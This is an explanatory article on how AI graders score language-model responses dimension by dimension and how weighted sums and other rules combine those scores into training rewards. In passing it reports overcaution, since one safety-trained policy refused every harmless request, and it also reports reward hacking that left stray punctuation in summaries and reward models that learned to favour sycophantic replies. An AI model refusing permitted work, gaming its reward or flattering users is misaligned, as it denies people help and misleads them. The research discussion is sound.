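# Scoring AI responses on separate dimensions with AI graders

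## How an AI grader scores one dimension at a time

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to tell better responses from worse ones to compare models and, above all, to train them. A common training method is to let a model write many responses and push it towards the ones that score well. At first, people gave most of the scores. Now a second language model, called an AI grader (papers also say "AI labeller" or "LLM judge"), often does this. It receives the response along with instructions for judging it, and returns a grade.

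A grader can give an overall judgement, which is a single score or preference for the whole response. It can also grade one named aspect, or dimension, at a time, such as honesty, helpfulness or politeness. Grading by dimension produces several scores, but training usually needs one, and researchers disagree about how to use them. Some add the scores up. Others think that one overall judgement works better, or that certain dimensions should be left out of the sum and used as limits or as separate rewards.

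### Why graders took over part of the labelling

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators read a user's message and two candidate responses and pick the better one. Tens of thousands of these choices then go into training a reward model, which learns to predict the response people would prefer and gives its prediction as a number.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that one human comparison of two summaries costs $0.67 at Google Cloud's annotation rates, while the same comparison by GPT-4 costs $0.06, even with two calls per pair. At those 2023 prices, 100,000 comparisons cost about $67,000 from people and $6,000 from GPT-4. The ratio is rough because the estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up a grader.

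Lee and colleagues tested whether cheaper AI labels produce worse models than human labels. They trained some models on human preferences and others on AI preferences, then asked human evaluators to compare both with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning from either. For summaries of Reddit posts, the evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, they did so 63% and 64% of the time. Neither difference between the two kinds of feedback was statistically significant. The trained models wrote longer summaries, which probably explains some of their gain over the baseline. Correcting for length lowered the summary figures to 59% and 61%, leaving the two kinds of feedback about as close as before. For harmless dialogue, the evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's responses harmless,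 against 76% for the human-feedback model.

Graders also agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked three students to judge 400 pairs of responses as win, tie or loss. GPT-4 matched an individual student's verdict 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs of students matched each other 55% to 58% of the time.

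All of this concerns overall preferences. AI graders are attractive for scoring separate dimensions because a developer can add a new one on demand. Suppose a company has a large set of human-labelled responses and wants to measure politeness too. With human annotators, it must write guidelines, train people to apply them, and pay them to read every response again. With a grader, it writes a new prompt and runs it over the stored responses. The prompt provides no evidence that the resulting number measures politeness, so somebody still has to check a sample of the scores against human ones.

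### One grading call, step by step

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) includes the full prompts for two AI graders, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harmlessness. Both ran on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

Each prompt gives the grader the conversation so far and then, under its own label, the response to be graded. The label matters because the user's message may itself be offensive or dangerous, and the grader should not mark the response down for that.

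The definition of the dimension comes next. Helpfulness here means how well the response satisfies the user's explicit request, and harmlessness covers the response's risk, safety and potential harm.

Each prompt also includes an instruction to ignore everything else. For helpfulness, the grader must ignore "safety, policy compliance, harmlessness, politeness, empathy, and tone". For harmlessness, it must ignore usefulness, completeness and relevance. Only the helpfulness prompt mentions politeness and tone, so a grader could still give a response a higher harmlessness score for its gentler manner. In the prompts' worked examples, a response that declines to give a private person's home address, explains why and offers alternatives should get 1 or 2 for helpfulness and 9 or 10 for harmlessness. A useless but innocent answer to an innocent question should get 7 to 9 for harmlessness. Without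 such instructions, a grader might well give the polite refusal decent marks on both dimensions because it looks like a good response in general.

The scale runs from 1 to 10 in five bands, each with a short description. For helpfulness, the lowest band covers refusals, the middle one partial answers with usable content, and the highest full and accurate answers that the user can act on. Helpfulness and harmlessness overlap a little, because responses in the top band for harmlessness should offer "appropriate alternatives and resources", which is a kind of help. The scheme has no honesty dimension, but accuracy counts towards helpfulness, so a false statement lowers the helpfulness score.

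Some designs then ask for reasoning before the score. Wiliński and colleagues instead require the grader to return one integer with no explanation, within a limit of 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Speed is a plausible reason, since their comparison run that trained directly on the two scores had 1,250 steps of 64 responses, or 80,000 responses and 160,000 grading calls. Cui and colleagues, who graded a fixed collection once, made GPT-4 write a rationale for every score. The measured benefit of reasoning is small. When Lee and colleagues asked their grader to explain itself before choosing between two summaries, its agreement with human choices rose from 76.1% to 77.5% with a short prompt, and from 77.4% to 78.0% with a detailed one. With the detailed prompt, reasoning made almost no difference for helpful or harmless dialogue. The size of the grader mattered far more. On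 summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model and 62.7% for the smallest.

Last, a program has to get a number out of the grader. The simple way is to read the integer that the grader prints. Lee and colleagues did something finer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so they took the probabilities of the scores 1 to 10, rescaled them to sum to one, and computed the average score that they imply:

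s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the grader puts probability 0.2 on a 6, 0.5 on a 7 and 0.3 on an 8, the score is the weighted average, 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1, instead of the printed integer 7. Two responses that would both print as 7 can now get different scores, and training needs those differences. The score was then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Practice has changed a lot since Lee and colleagues wrote the prompt used with this calculation. For helpful dialogue, they asked for one score from 1 to 10 for "the helpfulness and honesty" of a response, where 1 meant useless and dishonest and 10 meant perfectly helpful and honest. The scale describes only responses in which the two qualities are both low or both high. There is no obvious score for a response that is very useful but partly untrue, or for one that is honest but helps nobody. Both might get a 5, and a later reader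 couldn't tell which fault led to that score.

### Variants of the call

The methods described so far score a single response. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the grader sees two responses and picks one. Lee and colleagues kept the grader's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 and 0.4, instead of recording only its choice. A comparison can also cover a single dimension. For harmless dialogue, they asked which of two responses was more harmful.

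A grader that compares two responses doesn't need an absolute standard, but the order of the responses can bias its choice. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model still picked the same position in 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. The standard remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, but researchers handle the two results differently. Lee and colleagues averaged them. Wiliński and colleagues, who used pairwise comparisons to evaluate their finished models, counted disagreements as ties and left ties out of the win rate.

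Cui and colleagues used a format between these two. They put four responses to the same instruction into one prompt and asked for a separate score for each, hoping that the grader would use the responses as reference points for one another and apply a more consistent standard.

A developer with five dimensions can also choose between making five calls, each with its own definition and list of things to ignore, and asking for all five scores in one call. With a single call, the grader reads the response once instead of five times. But it also sees its earlier scores when producing each new one, which may encourage halo, a correlation between scores on different dimensions beyond what the responses justify. Wiliński and colleagues used a separate call for each dimension, as did Cui and colleagues.

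Many prompts fall between scoring each dimension and asking for an overall judgement. Lee and colleagues' detailed summarisation prompt defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then asks the grader to choose between two summaries. One version includes a worked example whose reasoning gives one summary 7 for coherence, 9 for accuracy, 6 for coverage and 7 overall. No formula connects these marks to the final choice, and only the choice is used in training. Other developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria that often applies to a single prompt. A grader checks the criteria one by one or together, and the result can serve as the reward in training.

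### From scores to a reward

Reinforcement learning turns scores into changed behaviour. The model being trained is called the policy, and the reward is the number that training pushes it to increase. The policy writes a complete response and then receives a reward for it. If the reward is higher than expected, an update to the policy's parameters makes every token of that response slightly more likely, and if it is lower, slightly less likely. The difference between the reward and the expected reward is called the advantage, and it sets the size and direction of the update. Lee and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward and used its prediction as the expected reward. Wiliński and colleagues used a method called GRPO, in which the policy writes several responses to the same prompt (four, in their case) and each reward is compared with the group's average. If the four rewards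 are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, and in the simplest form of the method the advantages are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Both teams also penalised the policy for drifting far from its starting point, to restrain reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward should measure. The penalty does not always succeed. The summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiments often ended in stray full stops and spaces, possibly because of reward hacking, and the team removed these before showing the summaries to people.

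The grader's scores can be used to train the policy in two ways. In the first, the grader labels a large collection of responses in advance, a reward model learns to reproduce the labels, and the reward model alone scores the policy's responses during training. This takes little compute, since the reward model can be small and the large grader labels responses only once. But the reward model learned from responses the policy wrote at the start, so its predictions get worse as training changes the policy's responses. In the second, the grader scores each new response during training, and that score is the reward. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries with graders of the same size, and human evaluators preferred the direct method's summaries 60% of the time. That is a single comparison on one task with a small grader. With a very large grader, the compute needed to score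 every response would matter more.

Either way, if the grader has scored several dimensions, something has to turn the scores into one reward. The formula that does this is the combination rule, and the most common rule to start from is the weighted sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are a response's scores on n dimensions, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, positive numbers that the developer chooses and that usually add up to one. When they do, equal weights make the sum a plain average. The ratio of two weights determines how many points on one dimension make up for a point lost on the other. If honesty has weight 0.6 and politeness 0.1, six more points of politeness make up for one lost point of honesty. A weighted sum permits some such trade whatever the weights, which is what its critics dislike most.

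Wiliński and colleagues trained policies on an equally weighted average of two scores as a baseline for their own method. The formula was (h + s)/20, where h is the helpfulness score and s the harmlessness score, each out of ten. They started with a small Qwen model that had already learned from 4,000 example responses. Before training on the average score, it beat the original Qwen model in 79.0% of the comparisons that were not ties. Afterward the figure was 73.8%, so this training seems to have done harm. With a small Gemma model, the same procedure raised the figure from 50.1% to 75.9%. It is hard to say why the two families differed, because one language model judged all these comparisons and the reported margins of error do not cover variation between training runs.

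Their own method keeps the two scores but combines them differently. A simple classifier receives the scores, the length of the response and a rough measure of its topics, and learns to tell the example responses from the policy's. The reward is the classifier's estimate of how much a response resembles the examples. The weights are learned from data, so nobody has to pick them. Starting from the same trained models, this method did better than the average for Qwen (85.8%) and worse for Gemma (61.8%).

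### UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, is an early large collection of AI scores by dimension. They took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and, for each one, randomly chose four models from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. This produced 255,864 responses. To make the responses more varied, they gave the models different principles to follow, such as expressing uncertainty or sticking to known facts.

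GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- Instruction-following: whether the response meets the goal and the restrictions of the task.
- Truthfulness: whether it agrees with the instruction and with real-world knowledge, and does not contradict itself.
- Honesty: whether the model shows what it knows and does not know, and expresses uncertainty accordingly.
- Helpfulness: whether it gives useful and correct answers to the problem.

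The scores total just over a million. Each dimension had its own prompt that described what each score from 1 to 5 should mean.

Truthfulness and honesty are separate dimensions, although everyday usage blurs them. A response that gets a date wrong but says it is unsure has failed on truthfulness and done reasonably well on honesty. Other dimensions overlap more. The definition of helpfulness asks for correct answers, so an error can lower that score as well as the truthfulness score. In one published example, the instruction-following score seems to have partly measured helpfulness too. A user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 gave a brief, sensible answer a 3 and a somewhat longer one a 4, in both cases for lack of detail, and gave the two longest answers full marks, even though the user had not asked for detail.

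To train a reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged each response's four scores and treated the response with the higher average in each pair as the preferred one. This produced 340,025 comparisons. They trained the model to score the two responses further apart when their averages differed more. The averages don't show which dimension decided a comparison, but the dataset keeps the separate scores, so they can still be combined differently.

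Cui and colleagues also compared a reward model trained on the averaged dimension scores with one trained on overall scores. GPT-4 had given each response an overall score from 1 to 10 along with a written critique. Both models were trained with the same additional human-labelled data. On four sets of human preferences, the model trained on averaged dimension scores picked the response people preferred 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on overall scores. Most of the difference came from one set, built on web-search answers, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. They point out that the scoring procedure could also explain the difference, because GPT-4 saw four responses together when it scored the dimensions but only one at a time when it gave the overall score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the separate dimensions or the side-by-side scoring helped.

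UltraFeedback showed that scores of this kind can train a better chatbot. Reinforcement learning against the reward model raised a 13-billion-parameter model's average win rate over fixed opponents on three benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%. This result calls for caution because GPT-4 both produced the scores and judged the responses. On a smaller sample, however, human judges gave the trained model a win rate of 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%.

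### A polite reply and a blunt one

An invented case shows how much a weighted sum depends on its weights. A user asks for help with a paragraph they wrote for a school newsletter. It falsely claims that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. One reply thanks the user warmly, rewrites the whole paragraph in smoother prose, and confirms the claim about the Great Wall. The other says the claim is false and has to go, calls the second sentence clumsy, and rewrites only that sentence.

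Suppose a grader scores each reply from 1 to 10 in three separate calls. The helpfulness score must not depend on whether the claims are true, because in this example the honesty score covers both false statements and misplaced confidence.

| | Honesty | Helpfulness | Politeness | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite reply, false claim | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6.67 | 5.1 |
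| Blunt reply, correct | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.00 | 7.5 |

The polite falsehood scores higher when the weights are equal, but the blunt correction scores much higher when honesty gets most of the weight. The two replies tie at 6.3 when the weights are 0.4 for honesty and 0.3 for each of the others, so a developer who considers honesty somewhat more important than politeness could choose weights that favor either reply.

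Training makes the higher-ranked reply more likely. If these are the only two replies in a group, equal weights give the polite one an advantage of about +0.33 and the blunt one −0.33, so the update makes confident, courteous errors of this sort a little more likely. The second set of weights gives advantages of −1.2 and +1.2, so the update makes such errors less likely, and its effect is stronger.

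Like the weights, the definitions of the dimensions can change the result. If the helpfulness prompt counts accuracy, as the one from Wiliński and colleagues does, the polite reply's helpfulness score might drop from 8 to 5. Its plain average would then be 5.67, and the blunt reply would now win at equal weights. Under UltraFeedback's definitions, the polite reply would probably do even worse. The false claim would lower its scores for truthfulness, helpfulness and honesty (because the reply expresses no doubt), and its courtesy wouldn't raise any score, because none of the four dimensions covers courtesy.

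## The case for scoring each dimension separately

A grader that picks the better of two responses has to notice every quality that matters in both and decide how much each one counts. It does this in one step and gives only a verdict. With separate scoring, the grader answers narrow questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, and a formula weights the answers. Researchers who favour this approach expect it to produce more accurate grades. They also expect to see which grade made a response win, and to change their priorities by changing the weights, without labelling anything again.

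Most of the evidence comes from three projects in 2023 and 2024. Their models were small, are now old, or both, so the figures are not a reliable measure of what graders can do in 2026.

The best figures on narrow questions come from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024). The researchers gave a grader 21 yes-or-no questions about responses they had also labelled by hand. Their largest grader, a model about the size of GPT-4, agreed with 99.6% of the labels for threatening language and 99.2% of those for insults. Its lowest agreement was 82.9%, on whether a response answered the request completely and accurately, which is the closest of the 21 questions to an overall judgement. This pattern fits the claim that narrow questions are easier, but the researchers published no figure for the same grader rating whole responses, and they had tuned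 its instructions on responses from the same labelled set.

Narrow questions did not make weak graders accurate. Average accuracy was 93.6% for the largest model and 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8% for three smaller ones, with the smallest doing worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Learning the weights from human choices

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, proposed to learn the weights from choices that people have already made. Their algorithm has five steps:

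1. Choose the dimensions. They used 13, among them helpfulness, factuality, readability, enough detail, bias and repetitiveness, and added the length of the response.
2. For every response and every dimension, ask a language model for a score from 1 to 10. The prompt stays the same except for the description of the dimension and of the two ends of the scale. For faults the scale runs backwards, so a 10 for bias means "not biased at all" and a high score is always good.
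3. Rescale each dimension's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a dimension with widely spread scores would count for more than one with bunched scores.
4. Take pairs of responses that people have compared, subtract one response's scores from the other's, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the human choice from the differences.
5. Score any new response with the weighted sum of its rescaled scores, using the weights from the regression.

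For responses A and B with scores a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, the regression in step 4 is

P(people prefer A) = σ(w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. There are only 14 of them. A standard reward model of the time had billions of adjustable parameters and could fit many more accidents of its training data.

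One of their examples shows how a developer can inspect the result. A user asks about the history of the Mona Lisa. One reply correctly attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci and places it in the Louvre, while the other credits an invented painter of the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 gave both replies the same score for detail, so detail contributes nothing to the difference. The correct reply leads by 1.41 on factuality and 1.05 on helpfulness. Multiplied by their fitted weights, 0.187 and 0.246, these leads add about 0.26 each. With readability and attention to context included, the total lead over the five published dimensions is 0.76, so the predicted probability that the correct reply is preferred is σ(0.76), or about 68%. A developer who thinks this probability should be higher can see which weights to raise.

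Go and colleagues compared the compositional method with a standard reward model on 20,000 comparisons sampled from each of two public datasets. Anthropic's dataset contains choices between AI replies, and SHP contains human-written replies to Reddit posts. The standard model was a fine-tuned Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters. They tested the compositional method with the same Flan-T5 as grader and with GPT-3.5.

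| Reward model | Win rate, Anthropic | Win rate, Reddit | Rank correlation, Anthropic | Rank correlation, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard, Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% | 0.665 | 0.057 |

For the win rates, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses from a 780-million-parameter model, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random response from the same 16. On the Anthropic data, the compositional method did much better, but on the Reddit data, the two Flan-T5 versions differed by less than the margin of error.

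The rank correlations measure over-optimisation, the reward hacking that occurs when a policy or selection procedure optimises too strongly against a reward model. Go and colleagues used a well-established reward model as a stand-in for true human preference. They trained each method on that model's labels, then used it to select the best response from increasingly large sets, up to 256 responses. As the set grows, the selected response's score under the learned model always rises. If its true score, the one given by the established model, rises too, the correlation is close to 1. On the Reddit data, the standard model's correlation was close to zero, so choosing from more responses raised the learned score without reliably raising the true score. The GPT-3.5 figures come from an easier test, because the cost of the grader limited it to sets of 16.

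It is less clear that scoring the dimensions separately caused the improvement. Go and colleagues also tested Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone. It had a win rate of 70.7% on the Anthropic data, compared with 75.4% for six dimensions and 74.2% for all 14, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. So most of the gain over the standard model's 58.8% came from prompting a language model for any score. Go and colleagues suspect that their sample was too small to train a standard reward model well, while a prompted model can use what it learned earlier. A standard model that other developers had trained on much more data, from several large datasets, reached 82.9% on the same test.

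These experiments compared selected responses and did not report how often each method predicted held-out human choices. For *Dataset Featurization* (2025), Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues later reran the compositional method with GPT-4 as grader and the same 14 dimensions. The method predicted 68.9% of held-out choices in the Anthropic data and 65.9% in the Reddit data. They did not train a standard reward model for comparison. Fifty dimensions that a program found automatically did about as well (68.1% and 67.9%), so the exact list of dimensions may matter less than one would think.

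### One reward model for each principle

Selecting among finished responses is an easier test than training on a reward, because the policy never adapts to the grader. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) used separate scores in full reinforcement learning.

A starting model wrote two responses to each prompt from the Anthropic collection, and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared them on one dimension at a time. Williams calls the dimensions principles and writes of 12 but lists 13: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness. Williams instructed the grader to judge the principle "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives" and to reply only with A or B, then trained one reward model per principle on these comparisons. During reinforcement learning,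 each reward model scored every new response, and a combination rule turned the scores into a reward. Most of the reward models were small sets of extra parameters added to a shared model, so by Williams's account training with twelve needed no more memory than training with one.

The policies were three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, plus Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Even Llama 2 7B, the largest, was far smaller than the leading models of 2024.

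The main baseline used a single reward model. For each pair, GPT-3.5-Turbo made one comparison under a general principle drawn from the list Anthropic had published for its own AI feedback. Williams measured how often each system predicted the human choices in the Anthropic data. The combined principles beat the single reward model under every combination rule tested. The combined principles with reward models based on GPT-2-medium also did slightly better than a single reward model based on Llama 2 7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

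The reward models for individual principles had even higher accuracy, but the accuracies probably measure different things, so this may not be further evidence that narrow questions are easier. Nobody had labelled the Anthropic data by principle, so the reward model for factuality must have been tested against GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels. One language model's labels may be more consistent than the choices of many people.

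Whatever questions they answer, 12 reward models combined might also beat one simply because they make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. To control for this, Williams trained 12 ordinary reward models on overall comparisons and combined them with the same rules. Williams concludes that separate principles outperformed the standard baselines, including this control. The lead over the control matters more to the argument than the lead over a single model, but its size is hard to judge because the accuracies appear only in a chart.

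Crowdworkers also preferred the Llama model trained on separate principles to the one trained on a single reward, by a large margin over more than 4,200 ratings. They held conversations of up to ten turns, and at each turn they saw two replies and chose the better one or declared a tie. A second experiment of the same size tested a Llama model whose reward models were all based on GPT-2-medium. It did about as well as the Llama model trained with a single reward model the same size as itself. Williams sees this as a way for small models to help supervise larger ones.

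GPT-4-Turbo judged a wider range of comparisons. The win rate over the single-reward version was very high for GPT-2-medium and lower for larger policies, though it remained significant. Williams expects less benefit for the largest models. The GPT-4-Turbo figures may also be too generous. GPT-4-Turbo could not declare ties, and for Llama its win rate roughly equalled the crowdworkers' wins and ties combined. Williams takes this as a sign that GPT-4-Turbo is a fair stand-in for people, but if people see no difference between two replies, a forced choice should split about evenly, and nearly all the ties seem to have gone to one side.

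### Combination rules that ought to differ

Williams tried seven combination rules. The simplest was a weighted sum, with weights fitted by logistic regression, much as Go and colleagues had done. In theory, a weighted sum adds nothing, because a single model could have learned the combined reward directly. Any practical benefit must come from people and graders finding the parts easier to specify than the whole.

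The other rules embody different attitudes to a bad score. The table applies the main ones to two invented responses with three scores each.

| Rule | Reward | Even response (6, 6, 6) | Uneven response (9, 9, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (equal weights) | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| Median | middle score | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimum | min(s₁, …, sₙ) | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Soft minimum, T = 1 | Σ pᵢsᵢ, where pᵢ = e^(−sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(−sⱼ/T) | 6.00 | 2.01 |
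| Average less disagreement, λ = 0.1 | average − λ × variance | 6.00 | 5.58 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 6.00 | 5.45 |

The average and the median favour the uneven response, and all the other rules favour the even one. The minimum uses only the worst score. The soft minimum gives most of the weight to low scores, and raising the temperature T brings it closer to the average. Subtracting the variance penalises responses whose scores differ. The geometric mean needs positive scores and approaches zero when any of them does. The remaining rule takes a low quantile, about a third of the way up from the worst score, so that no single bad score decides the reward.

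In practice, the rule used to combine the scores made little difference. The rules predicted human choices about equally well, although only the weighted sum had weights fitted to those choices. Williams also trained GPT-2-medium policies with the different rules and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results. The differences were no larger than noise.

A likely explanation is that responses such as (9, 9, 2) were rare. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on the principles were correlated, in some cases strongly, and when one response is better on nearly every score, all these rules rank it higher. If this explanation is right, the finding holds only for data in which the dimensions seldom conflict. The finding also doesn't mean that any weights will work. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a safety training method for reasoning models whose reward has four parts, three of them with adjustable weights. When one of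 those weights was four times the other two, training became noticeably unstable and the final scores were worse.

### Why sycophancy received a negative weight

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Williams's reward model for it evidently gave higher scores to less sycophantic responses, so a developer would expect its weight to be positive. But when Williams fitted the weights to the human choices in the Anthropic data, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight. The responses people had chosen were more sycophantic than those they had rejected, so the formula took points away from responses for being less sycophantic.

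Logistic regression finds the weights that best reproduce the choices in the data, whatever people's reasons for making them. This causes no trouble for most principles, because developers and annotators both want replies that are relevant, factual and easy to understand. But a flattering reply flatters the same annotator who judges it, and the annotator may well enjoy that. If annotators favored flattering replies, a developer who treats the fitted weights as a measure of what is good will train the model to flatter.

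A negative weight can also be an accident. In Go and colleagues' model, attention to the user's individual preferences had a slightly negative weight with both graders. With Flan-T5 as grader, so did relevance and readability, although hardly anyone prefers irrelevant replies. When several scores carry nearly the same information, a regression can give one too much weight and compensate with a negative weight on another. The weights also depend on the grader. For the same human choices, readability had a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5 and −0.120 with Flan-T5. Overlap is less likely to explain the sycophancy result, since sycophancy correlated only weakly with Williams's other principles. Still, that result rests on one dataset and on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments of what counts as sycophantic.

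The sycophancy result also best illustrates the value of separate scores. A standard reward model trained on the same human choices would probably have learned to favour flattery too, and nobody could have detected this by inspecting its parameters. With separate scores, a developer can set the weight to zero or make it positive, then train the policy again without collecting new comparisons. Williams found that this change slightly lowers accuracy on human choices. This isn't a reason to avoid the change, because accuracy here means agreement with the same choices that favoured sycophantic replies.

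### Fitting the weights to a written policy

Mu and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting their weights to a set of rules. They started with a policy that states which requests a chatbot should refuse and how. If a user asks for help with a crime, the chatbot should apologize briefly and refuse plainly, without a lecture. If a user talks about self-harm, it should acknowledge their feelings, encourage them to seek help and give no methods. If a question is harmless, it should simply answer.

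The researchers broke this policy down into the 21 yes-or-no statements mentioned above, which they call propositions. Examples are "Response contains a short apology" and "Uses language that is threatening." The grader could answer only yes or no, and the score was the probability it gave to yes. From these probabilities a program also estimated how likely the response was to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to containing forbidden content. The classes served as additional scores. The total reward was

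R = R_h + w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ

where R_h comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness alone, and φ₁ to φₙ are the scores from the grader.

To fit the weights, a language model wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that deserves refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one that gave the user the forbidden content. The policy determines how these four should rank, so no person had to compare them. The fitting procedure then minimised a penalty, called a hinge loss, over all pairs of a better and a worse response:

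max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The penalty is zero if the better response leads by at least 1 point, 0.6 if it leads by 0.4, and 1.5 if it trails by 0.5. The calculation took a couple of minutes on a laptop because there were no more than about two dozen weights to find. The researchers needed human labels for only 518 responses, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

They compared the resulting policy with one trained on human safety labels and with one trained only for helpfulness. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

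| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it also combines scores by a rule. Rule-based rewards clearly beat human labels on F1 because they caused far fewer needless refusals, but a developer who cares most about safety might still choose the model trained on human labels. The rule-based model's F1 score is 1.3 points higher than that of the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training. The standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8, so this lead could be chance. On a harder set of unsafe prompts from real users, however, automated checks found 96.0% of responses safe with rule-based rewards and 69.3% with helpfulness training alone.

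The project also illustrates why propositions are easier to update than human labels. The first policy trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the test. The annotators' data contained too few examples of needless refusals with low ratings, which the team discovered only after training. They fixed the dataset by hand and trained again. With propositions, a developer who finds that the grader misjudges refusals can rewrite one prompt, and the correction applies to every response.

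Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, evenly spaced from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content. In tests with a much smaller policy, the F1 score was nearly the same with these weights (93.1) as with fitted ones (94.1). But only 2.9% of the refusals had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% with fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised the share to 67.5%. The added scores had been too small relative to the helpfulness reward to affect the style of refusals, and the F1 score did not reflect this because it does not measure style. Williams's finding that the combination rules performed alike also rests on summary measures of this kind, so it may hide similar differences.

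Later work has kept the basic design and refined the grading. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) first asked Llama 3 70B to score how well a response followed a rule on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model nearly always returned 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper switched to a yes-or-no question and used the probability of yes minus the probability of no as the score. When a rule about animal protection is applied to a conversation about cybercrime, both probabilities are low, so the score stays near zero. In the *SAVeR²* experiments, a grader with explicit written scoring guidelines came significantly closer to human scores than the same grader without them. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lets the weights vary with the prompt.

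Rules of this kind suit behaviour that a developer can describe exactly. Mu and colleagues expect them to work less well for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where nobody can list in advance what makes the result good. They suggest using rules for definite requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preference data for qualities like coherence. Their own system was similar, since R_h supplied an overall judgement of helpfulness. When they removed R_h for safety-related prompts and trained on the propositions alone, the policy refused harmless requests slightly more often.

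## The case for one overall judgement

Mu and colleagues would keep overall judgements for qualities that are hard to put into rules. A broader argument for them is that a grader giving one score to the whole response can weigh each quality differently depending on the request, which a fixed list with fixed weights doesn't allow.

### What a fixed formula gets wrong

The importance of a dimension depends on the request. Suppose one user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and another wants help with a letter of condolence. Each gets two candidate replies. The cold reply scores 9 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, and the warm reply scores 7 and 9. Most people would want the cold reply about the painkiller and the warm one for the letter. If accuracy has weight w and warmth has weight 1 − w, the cold reply wins when

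9w + 3(1 − w) > 7w + 9(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 0.75. Any weight above 0.75 picks the wrong letter, and any weight below it picks the wrong dose. A grader that reads the request can choose differently each time.

Dimensions also interact. Imagine that a sensible person gives these overall marks to four replies to the same question:

| | Blunt | Courteous |
|---|---|---|
| True | 7 | 9 |
| False | 2 | 1 |

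In the table, courtesy raises the true reply's score by two points but lowers the false reply's by one, because a pleasant tone makes a falsehood easier to believe. A weighted sum must add the same amount for courtesy in both rows, so no choice of weights can reproduce the table. Taking the minimum or the product of the separate scores comes closer. Once honesty is the lowest score, courtesy adds nothing to the minimum and very little to the product. But neither rule can lower a reply's score for courtesy, so a courteous lie still scores at least as high as a blunt one.

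Any list of dimensions leaves something out. UltraFeedback's four dimensions don't cover courtesy, and few lists would include a criterion for replying in the user's language. A grader asked for one overall judgement can mark a reply down for a fault nobody foresaw, though it may not.

These arguments concern what an overall grader can do, but the weights it actually uses are hidden and may be bad. The annotators whose choices favoured sycophantic replies were also giving overall judgements.

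### One principle instead of a list

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on how long a list of written principles a grader needs. The experiment used Anthropic's AI feedback method, which trains a reward model on the choices a grader makes using those principles.

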